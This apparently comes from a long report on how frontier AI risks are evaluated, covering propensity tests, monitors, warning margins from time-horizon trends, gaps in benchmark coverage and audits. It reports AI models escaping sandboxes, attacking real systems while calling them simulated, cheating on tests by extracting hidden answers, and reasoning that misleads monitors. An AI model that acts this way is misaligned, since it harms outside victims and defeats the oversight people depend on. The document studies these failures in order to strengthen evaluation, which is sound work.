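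The models ranked differently in a second set of scenarios, about ordinary programming work, where evaluators counted how often each one tried to escape its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried, though it had taken severely harmful actions in 33% of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of escape attempts, 70%, but had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of the hacking runs. How often a model oversteps in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to how often it will in another, and a single "recklessness" score would hide the difference.

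Anthropic also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. The production models' clean results are more informative because the test can detect a model with the problem. But the wide margin implies only about 50 runs. If each production model had a similar number, the upper bound on its attack rate would be about 6%.

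### When a model recognises the test

Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in real use. If so, a clean record is evidence only of how a model behaves in tests, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to real use, however many runs there are.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse than it would in real use. Barnett and Thiergart worried about systems that behave well because they recognise a test, but in Anthropic's rebuilt hacking scenario, recognition seems to have made behaviour worse. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action there, its written reasoning had described the setting, or the people in it, as fake. The setting was in fact simulated, so the models might have been more careful in a real one.

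The real incident with Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt this. During the incident, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic later reran the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make the setting look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what the model believed based solely on what the model had written.

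Testing a model in a closed simulation protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that the situation isn't real. Open internet access makes the test more realistic, but a model that behaves badly can then attack real people or organizations.

### How much propensity tests can show

AISI thinks that information from past incidents is valuable for assessing models and that it could substantially scale up its methods. There is good evidence for this view, since the tests distinguished Mythos 5 from its successors in the hacking scenario and identified a model that researchers had deliberately made worse. If an agent oversteps in a third of runs, a few dozen runs are enough to detect the problem, and a company can then choose a different model for that kind of work or keep the agent off the internet.

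Barnett and Thiergart think that such tests can reveal misalignment but never give robust evidence that a system is aligned. They discuss *honeypots*, in which evaluators give a system an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. A system that tries to do harm has shown that it can misbehave, but one that doesn't may be well aligned or may have recognised the test.

They are right that no number of passed honeypot tests can guarantee an agent's good behavior. But a rough estimate of how often the agent oversteps in a familiar kind of task can still help a company decide how closely to watch it. The objection is much stronger for situations that nobody has tested. AISI itself calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and open technical question, and tests built from last summer's incidents mainly catch repeats of those incidents.

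A third view is that assessments should rely mostly on observing real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before wider internal use by agents, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The paper considers tests before release necessary, but for control it would rely more on releasing a model in stages, watching it live, handling incidents and regularly renewing permission to use it.

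Observation doesn't require building a realistic test, and it provides far more runs to study. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests, training and other internal work. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further case as serious as the four. Jones and colleagues suggest that their forecasting method could also be applied to live use. It would track how close a model has come to a harmful answer and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk.

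But a monitor can miss bad behaviour if the model's written reasoning is misleading. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A newer set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them with sandbox escapes in mind and tested them on incidents it already knew about.

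Missed incidents also weaken the statistics. If a monitor detects a share d of harmful runs, n runs without an alarm put an upper bound of about 3/(n × d) on the rate of harmful runs. For a million runs without an alarm, the bound is three in a million if the monitor catches every harmful run, six in a million if it catches half, and 300 in a million if it catches one in a hundred. To estimate d, evaluators have to give the monitor examples of bad behaviour, which usually come from tests or past incidents.

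Monitoring after the event may also detect a problem only after it has caused some harm. The software repository removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. An agent that had copied itself to computers outside its operators' control would be much harder to remove.

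## How early a test must give warning

A developer may need months to secure its computers against thieves, train classifiers or build better monitors. If a test first detects a dangerous ability in a model that is already in use, work on these safeguards starts too late. Evaluators therefore need to decide when to test and how low a score should count as a warning, and both decisions depend on a forecast of how fast the ability will grow.

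### Whether precursors appear in time

The usual procedure in safety frameworks depends on weaker, related abilities, called precursors, appearing early enough for someone to act on them. Barnett and Thiergart explain that the dangerous ability must be impossible to develop without the precursor, and that the gap between the two must be wide enough for at least one test to fall inside it. They measure this gap in the computing power used in training.

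Some precursor abilities seem bound to appear before the dangerous ones. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But nobody can prove such an order in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared predicting a model's abilities before training to "a fun guessing game". Two abilities may also appear together if the same improvement produces both.

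Danger can also arrive suddenly even when the precursor improves smoothly. In the 32-step cyberattack, complete attacks went from rare to common because of a small gain in reliability at each step.

The gap has been longer in biology. A model beat expert virologists on a written exam by April 2025, yet a laboratory trial that summer found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the core tasks. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody can currently justify assuming the gap is long enough. This is a strong objection to treating missing precursors as proof of safety, but an official deciding when to start work on safeguards needs only a reasonable estimate of the time left.

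### Calculating the margin

Suppose safeguards take L months to prepare and the measured ability doubles every d months. The ability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/d) while the developer prepares. If the safeguards must be ready when the ability reaches a threshold T, the alarm must sound at

A = T ÷ 2^(L/d)

The table applies this to safeguards that take six months. It uses an invented threshold of software tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work.

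| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 88 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 57 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 39 hours |

A model may cross the alarm level the day after a test, so L also has to include the interval between tests. If preparation takes six months and the doubling time is four months, the margin rises from 2.8 to 4.8 with a test every three months, and to 8 with a test every six months.

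The formula works only if the trend continues. If an evaluator sets the margin for a seven-month doubling time and the ability then doubles every 89 days, the developer gets two and a half months of warning instead of six. The measure must also track the danger. A programming score may double steadily and still be a poor guide to when beginners will be able to make a virus.

### METR's time horizon

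The doubling times in the table are all based on one measure, the *50% time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

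METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Results are uneven even on tasks near that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

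Estimates of the horizon's doubling time depend heavily on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, using a larger set of tasks and new testing software. That March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the true doubling time was probably somewhat longer than 89 days.

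Analysts also disagree about which past period best predicts future growth. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this takes up a sizable share of their computing budget, they can't keep expanding it as quickly.

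Waiting for a clear trend is also risky, as Cotra (now at METR) found in early 2026. On 14 January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Her forecast allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend. By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

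However, Opus 4.6's confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is roughly 15 months of growth at a four-month doubling time. The uncertainty was therefore larger than the six months of warning that an evaluator might want.

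Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is small and biased, and that its tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as dealing with other people and facing the consequences of mistakes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

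Most of this criticism doesn't affect a margin, which depends only on the doubling time, but it does affect the date on which the alarm sounds. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one and the doubling time is four months, an alarm set in hours will sound almost five months late, leaving about one month of the planned six.

### When the measure stops working

Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

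METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR didn't consider any of these values reliable. If the alarm is set at 57 hours, the lowest estimate leaves more than nine months before the horizon reaches it, the middle estimate is already past it, and the highest is well past even the 160-hour threshold.

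Stricter marking wouldn't fully solve this, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours in May. Evaluators need tasks well above the alarm level to tell whether a model has just passed it or is already near the threshold. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and wouldn't fully automate AI research, but it couldn't have concluded this from the time horizon alone.

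Later assessments have used other measures. In September, in what it called a preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evidence from public models and concluded that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

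### How quickly developers have crossed thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework has two upper levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra*, it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. If safeguards for the Critical level take six months to prepare, OpenAI had to start work on them within about a month of the High rating to have them ready by then.

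Anthropic's threshold for automated research left even less time. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal, and to monitor all its internal AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it hadn't reached that point. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November. A company that reports on its risks every three to six months could cross such a threshold between reports.

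The estimates changed quickly. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the documentation for Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later estimate was about 1.7, and METR's November report raised it to about 1.9, partly because it included newer internal models.

Faster progress also makes existing margins too narrow. When the doubling time halves, the required margin is squared, so 1.8 becomes 3.3 and 2.8 becomes 8. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace comes from an index of benchmark scores, so it doesn't convert exactly into time horizons, but it is still a good reason to recalculate the margin whenever new measurements come in, instead of fixing it once in a safety framework.

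### Testing before internal use and after release

The November estimate drew on three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, employees using the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People tend to judge their own productivity poorly, so the figure of 12 deserves little weight, but the models were clearly in heavy use before any outsider could buy them.

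Tests just before release come too late for some scenarios. While only employees have access to a model, it can escape its sandbox, thieves can steal its weights, or it can help build its successor. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers now accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create. For these scenarios, safeguards must be ready before internal use begins, or even before training finishes, so evaluators have to test partly trained versions and measure the warning time from those tests.

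Outside evaluators rarely get that much time. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, and a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also can't cover every model. In August 2026 its public chart still had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Evaluators also need to repeat tests after release, because better tools can make the same model more dangerous, as Project Naptime's scaffolding did with GPT-4 Turbo. If an evaluator thinks later tools could double a model's score, the alarm level should be set at half what it would otherwise be. Later tests can show whether that allowance was large enough. Evaluators should run these tests on a fixed schedule and also after any major improvement in agent software, since attackers won't wait for the next scheduled test to use it.

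### The cost of false alarms

Wide margins will set off alarms for models far below the threshold. Safeguards cost money and block some legitimate users, and people may start to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

The best evidence that this could happen comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold error would make an alarm sound about 20 months too early.

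Estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggest that the error is mostly in the level. Agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, the length of task that agents complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. At 80% success, however, Naam finds much slower growth than the forecasts, so the conclusion may depend on how reliable an agent has to be. Either way, evaluators should set the alarm and the threshold on the same kind of task, because a tidy benchmark task isn't equivalent to real research that takes a person the same number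 of hours.

A test result that everybody expects isn't a very useful warning either. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Learning that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects would raise the superforecasters' median to 18% and barely change the experts'. Learning that it had beaten them at RE-Bench, a set of day-long tasks, would make little difference to either group's forecast, because many already expected that by 2027. A developer could use such a result as a cue to start preparing, but choosing a start date in advance would work almost as well.

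Whether a wide margin is worth its false alarms depends on whether late safeguards do more harm than early ones. If an evaluator uses the 4.1 margin and growth slows to a doubling every seven months, the alarm will sound about 14 months before the threshold, and the safeguards will be ready eight months early. With the 1.8 margin and a doubling every 89 days, they will be three and a half months late. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the wide margin is better whenever a month without safeguards does more harm than about 2.4 months of unnecessary ones. This is nearly always true for a severe scenario but may not be for minor fraud.

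Developers can reduce the burden of an early warning by having the first alarm trigger only preparation, such as security work and a trial of the classifiers, and restricting users only when a model is closer to the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart allow for something similar with "yellow lines", beyond which development continues only with extreme caution, and "red lines", where it stops. More frequent testing also reduces the necessary margin. With six months of preparation and a four-month doubling time, testing every month instead of every six months cuts the margin from a factor of 8 to a factor of 3.4.

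## Scenarios that current evaluations leave out

Evaluations cannot warn of a danger that nobody tests for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a list of dangers to compare with the available tests. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They considered five the most severe: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and false information. Evaluators have many tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but no test of a model can measure how recklessly companies are competing.

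The panel's list of risks is more useful than its probability estimates. Even with practical precautions, the panel's average estimate for each of the 24 risks was above a 5% chance of catastrophe, which could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by these estimates is lower, and $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than a million deaths.

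### Drawing up a coverage map

Evaluators can find gaps by making a table with scenarios and their steps as rows and kinds of evidence as columns, then marking which evidence exists. The table below covers one important step in each of six scenarios. The marks are rough judgements as of late 2026, and "little" includes none.

| Scenario and example step | Tests of models | Trials with people | Field data | Risk models with numbers |
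|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse: a novice makes a virus | Many | Some | Little | Some |
| Cyberattack: criminals break into a company | Many | Little | Some | Some |
| Loss of control: an agent escapes its sandbox | Some | Less relevant | Some | Little |
| Large-scale manipulation: a campaign changes people's votes | Some | Many | Little | Little |
| Concentration of power: AI agents carry out orders that officials would refuse | Little | Little | Little | Little |
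| Failures among agents: one agent's error spreads to others | Little | Less relevant | Little | Little |

A full map would have a row for every step in a scenario. In the biological scenario, most tests would fall in the rows for knowledge, and the rows for obtaining materials and avoiding the police would be nearly empty. A mark in a row would show that evidence exists, but not that it is valid. The number of tests is a poor measure of coverage, because a tenth virology exam would raise the total without covering another step.

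### What the published counts measure

Published reviews mostly count tests. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) produced the best-known count in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They collected the evaluations of social and ethical risks that they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider systems such as the labour market. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the evaluations addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks* swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.

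The capability layer includes any test of a system's output, so it contains much of what other evaluators would call propensity testing. The collection also depended on what the team and its reviewers happened to know. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, searched more systematically for work up to 15 December 2023 and found the same pattern in more than 200 evaluations. Even well-covered areas had gaps. For example, 23% of the 95 evaluations of offensive or unrepresentative output measured bias by testing associations between two genders and occupations. Both reviews predate most work on AI agents.

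In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) took 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each one with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice. Only 17 questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, 31 concerned hacking and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research, or whether it would collude with other AI systems.

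The AI model's labels agreed well with the researchers' labels on a sample of 597 questions. But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions are about those weapons, the sample probably contained none of them, so the check is weak evidence that the model labels rare categories accurately. Even if the model missed nine out of ten such questions, the true number would be only 170, or less than 0.1% of the total.

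The reported 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation is more misleading. Prandi and colleagues added up the labels for five categories that they linked to manipulation, so a question with several labels could be counted more than once. Most of the total came from hallucination, a model's tendency to state false information as fact. The researchers counted most questions in MMLU, a large general-knowledge exam, as tests of hallucination because a model might answer them wrongly. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned persuasion, manipulation or deception. A regulator who saw only the total would think that manipulation was the best-tested risk.

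The study left out specialised and confidential tests, so its zeros don't show that nobody tests for these abilities. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of self-replication, on which models' success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Prandi and colleagues show only that a developer can't demonstrate compliance with the EU code by publishing scores on popular benchmarks.

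A more recent study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), examined 40 benchmarks and found that nine mainly address risks among several agents, such as collusion and information leaks. It describes rapid growth in this area, but comparing its nine with the zero in Bench-2-CoP wouldn't measure that growth, because the two studies examined different kinds of benchmark.

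### Gaps that begin in developers' policies

Developers may also fail to test a scenario because their safety frameworks never describe it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, including risk modelling. Meta scored highest on risk modelling at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. No developer published probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

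Nine of the 12 developers monitored two to four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they chose those areas. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas that the assessors suggested, including harmful manipulation. Nearly all the developers scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that weren't already on their lists.

Cohere did explain why it left out autonomous and self-replicating AI. It said that research on the likelihood of these risks used immature methods and often lacked a clear account of how the harm would happen. That is a fair criticism of the research, but it is a poor reason not to investigate the risk, because the evidence will stay weak if developers exclude every scenario with weak evidence.

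These scores measure what developers promise in public, not what they do, so a developer can score badly despite having good internal risk models or score well while breaking its promises. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

### Persuasion, a measured ability with an unknown effect

In other cases evaluators have measured an ability carefully, but how much severe harm that ability could cause is still unclear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main set-up, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted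 with an AI model about something non-political.

The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

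The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as a debater. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Elicitation matters because evaluators who tested the AI only under these limits would have missed its lead.

The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Getting people to give money is closer to the skill a fraudster needs, although people have good reason to trust a well-known charity more than a stranger.

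None of this gives the probability that someone could use AI to swing an election. A simple risk model would be

Votes changed = voters × share who have the conversation × share of those who change their vote × share of changes that last until election day

Suppose there are 10 million voters, 1% have the conversation, 5% of those change their vote, and half of the changes last. The campaign then changes 2,500 votes. It changes 250 if only 0.1% have the conversation, and 25,000 if 10% do. The number of people reached therefore changes the result a hundredfold in this example, while AI moved opinions only about 1.6 times as far as the debaters did in the first experiment. The experiments can't measure how many voters would talk politics with a campaign's AI for a quarter of an hour, because their participants had agreed to take part.

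AI may also make the most difference by reaching more people. A campaign can run thousands of copies of a model at once, far more than the number of champion debaters it could hire. Its rivals can do the same, so the effects may partly cancel out. To estimate the risk, evaluators now need data from real campaigns more than another contest between AI and debaters. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly use AI to research political issues. That helps, but usage figures don't show whether anyone is deliberately influencing the answers.

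Reach matters much less when an AI is trying to persuade a single person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system might use persuasion on the people who audit it. But auditors can check an AI's claims against other evidence, so results from members of the public may not apply to them.

### Failures among many agents

A company that tests its agent alone can miss failures that involve several agents. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent to order medicine, and each agent places a badly wrong order on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day gets the wrong medicine, and its neighbours can help. If all the agents run on the same model and the same unusual input triggers the error in each of them, all 1,000 hospitals may get the wrong medicine on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of errors and the test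 results for any one agent are the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous because the hospitals can't help each other.

Evaluators could distinguish the two by giving the same unusual inputs to many agents and recording how often they fail together. They would also need to connect the agents to each other, because one agent can take another's error as an instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found no benchmark for such cascading failures or for coordination problems that emerge over long periods in real deployments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited empirical evidence on collusion and correlated failures among agents.

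### Why the gaps persist

Cost is an obvious reason evaluations leave out these scenarios. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour and ran a tournament with 1,154 people just to select the most persuasive members of the public. A multiple-choice test that a computer can mark costs far less.

Researchers and developers also use easy-to-run tests beyond their original purpose. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and Winobias, which researchers built to test whether language models could work out whom a pronoun refers to. The tests paired genders with occupations, so developers began using them to measure social bias in general. Researchers then used the same pairing to test image generators, even though they were building those tests from scratch and could have measured other kinds of bias. Reusing a test makes sense when developers are short of time, but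 it can also reproduce the test's gaps.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can test. They can often query a company's model, but they can't inspect its training data or filters. Companies also commission confidential evaluations, so some scenarios that appear untested may have been tested privately. Unclear rules have added to the problem. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, complained that the EU's AI Act referred to "high impact capabilities" without specifying them, so evaluators had to guess which tests regulators would want.

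The hardest gaps to close involve harms that arise between organisations. If two companies' agents fail only when they interact, neither company can find the problem by testing its own product. Twenty agent products form 190 pairs, and no company is responsible for testing any of them. Incentives make this worse, because a developer that skips such a test may leave other people to suffer the consequences. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and public authorities the most responsibility for addressing them.

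### When a missing test isn't neglect

Some scenarios may be better assessed with other kinds of evidence, so an empty cell in the column for model tests doesn't always mean that evaluators have neglected the scenario. Labour statistics can track unemployment, and electricity records can track some environmental harm. If the worry is that competition makes developers careless, officials could record how long each company tests a model before release and whether that time is shrinking.

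Assessing the risk that AI will help concentrate power requires several kinds of evidence. Suppose a head of government wants to give an unlawful order and replaces the officials who might refuse it with AI agents. Evaluators can test whether the agents would also refuse the order. But they also need to know who can change the agents' instructions, whether a legislature or court can see those changes, and how many officials the government has already replaced. Procurement records and employment figures are better sources for these facts than a model's outputs.

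Some scenarios remain untested even though a basic test seems simple. The software that runs AI agents often summarises a long job so that the model can keep working on it, and a summary might leave out an instruction such as "never delete customer records". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found no benchmark for this. Without waiting for incident reports, evaluators could give an agent a prohibition, make the job long enough to require a summary, and check whether the agent still obeys.

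Field data, like the monitoring of agents, often reveals a problem only after the harm has occurred. That delay is tolerable for a gradual rise in fraud, because officials can respond as reports come in, but much less so for a seizure of power, after which they may no longer be able to respond. Officials therefore need indicators that change early, such as who controls the agents' instructions, and tests of the steps a model would have to perform in a seizure.

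Incident reports and simulations are also more useful together. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on experience in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that evaluators should choose measures that apply to real-world performance and keep refining them. If hospitals reported every seriously wrong order and the model behind it, evaluators could see which failures coincided, recreate those conditions in a simulation, and test the next model before any hospital used it.

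## What audits can establish that model tests cannot

Hospitals can report every wrong order an AI agent places, but they can't tell whether its developer saw the same fault months earlier and didn't disclose it. That evidence is in the developer's records, which outsiders can read only with the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

Tests before release also miss models that companies never release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model itself. Apollo does this kind of inspection, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack supports it.

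### Auditing a model, a system or a company

An audit of a *model* checks claims about what the model can do and tends to do, and it can uncover selective reporting. Suppose a dangerous model has a 60% chance of scoring above the developer's threshold in any reasonable test set-up, independent of its scores in the others. A developer who tries five set-ups and publishes only the lowest score then has a 92% chance of reporting a reassuring result (1 − 0.6⁵). An outsider who repeats the published test will probably get the same low score, but an auditor who can see the full list of test runs will find the other four.

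An audit of a *deployed system* covers the model and its filters, monitors, tools and permissions, so it can detect disabled safeguards. For example, a developer might switch off a classifier for a large customer or its own staff while leaving it on for the public. A figure for monitoring coverage can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

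An audit of a *company's governance* examines who has access to what, who makes decisions, and what happens when something goes wrong. It helps assess the risks of stolen model weights, unsafe internal use and unreported incidents. A model's answers don't reveal how many employees could copy its weights, so an auditor has to inspect the access controls or, with permission, try to steal the weights. To find unreported incidents, the auditor needs the company's logs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, claims the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", a number that testing OpenAI's models could not confirm or refute.

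An auditor who examines each part separately can still miss a failure between them. For example, a monitor may correctly flag a dangerous action and careful staff may review flags, but a filter in between may discard the flag before anyone reads it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error and recommends auditing the organisation as a whole.

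### Compliance audits and open-ended assessments

A *compliance audit* checks a company against a written standard, such as its own safety framework. An *open-ended assessment* starts from a possible harm and looks for ways it could happen, whether or not a rule forbids them.

Compliance audits are easier to repeat and compare, and they catch obvious breaches, such as a missing risk report. But a company can pass by promising very little. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and claims, while adding independence and expertise. An auditor who may only confirm claims can't report a danger the developer has made no claims about.

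In March 2026, METR piloted an open-ended assessment at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks on site trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a compliance checklist would be unlikely to include it.

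A clean result, however, is hard to interpret. If one person finds nothing in three weeks, the systems may be sound, or an attacker with more resources might find a flaw with just one more week. A compliance audit produces a definite result, though often on an easier question.

### How access limits the conclusion

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
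|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released model does with its safeguards on | Whether staff use a different model or weaker safeguards |
| Unfiltered model, or versions saved during training | What the model can do if safeguards fail, and how its behaviour changed in training | Whether these are the versions the company actually uses |
| Internal documents | Whether public claims match the company's records | Whether the records are complete and true |
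| Staff | How people apply the procedures, and which problems nobody wrote down | Whether staff feel free to speak |
| Live systems | Whether monitors, sandboxes and access controls work | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Auditors can learn things from versions of a model saved during training that they couldn't learn from the finished model. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor with only the final version could measure the final rate but couldn't trace when it began to rise or which training exercises were responsible. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to stop stating such thoughts, in which case the final version would show no sign of them.

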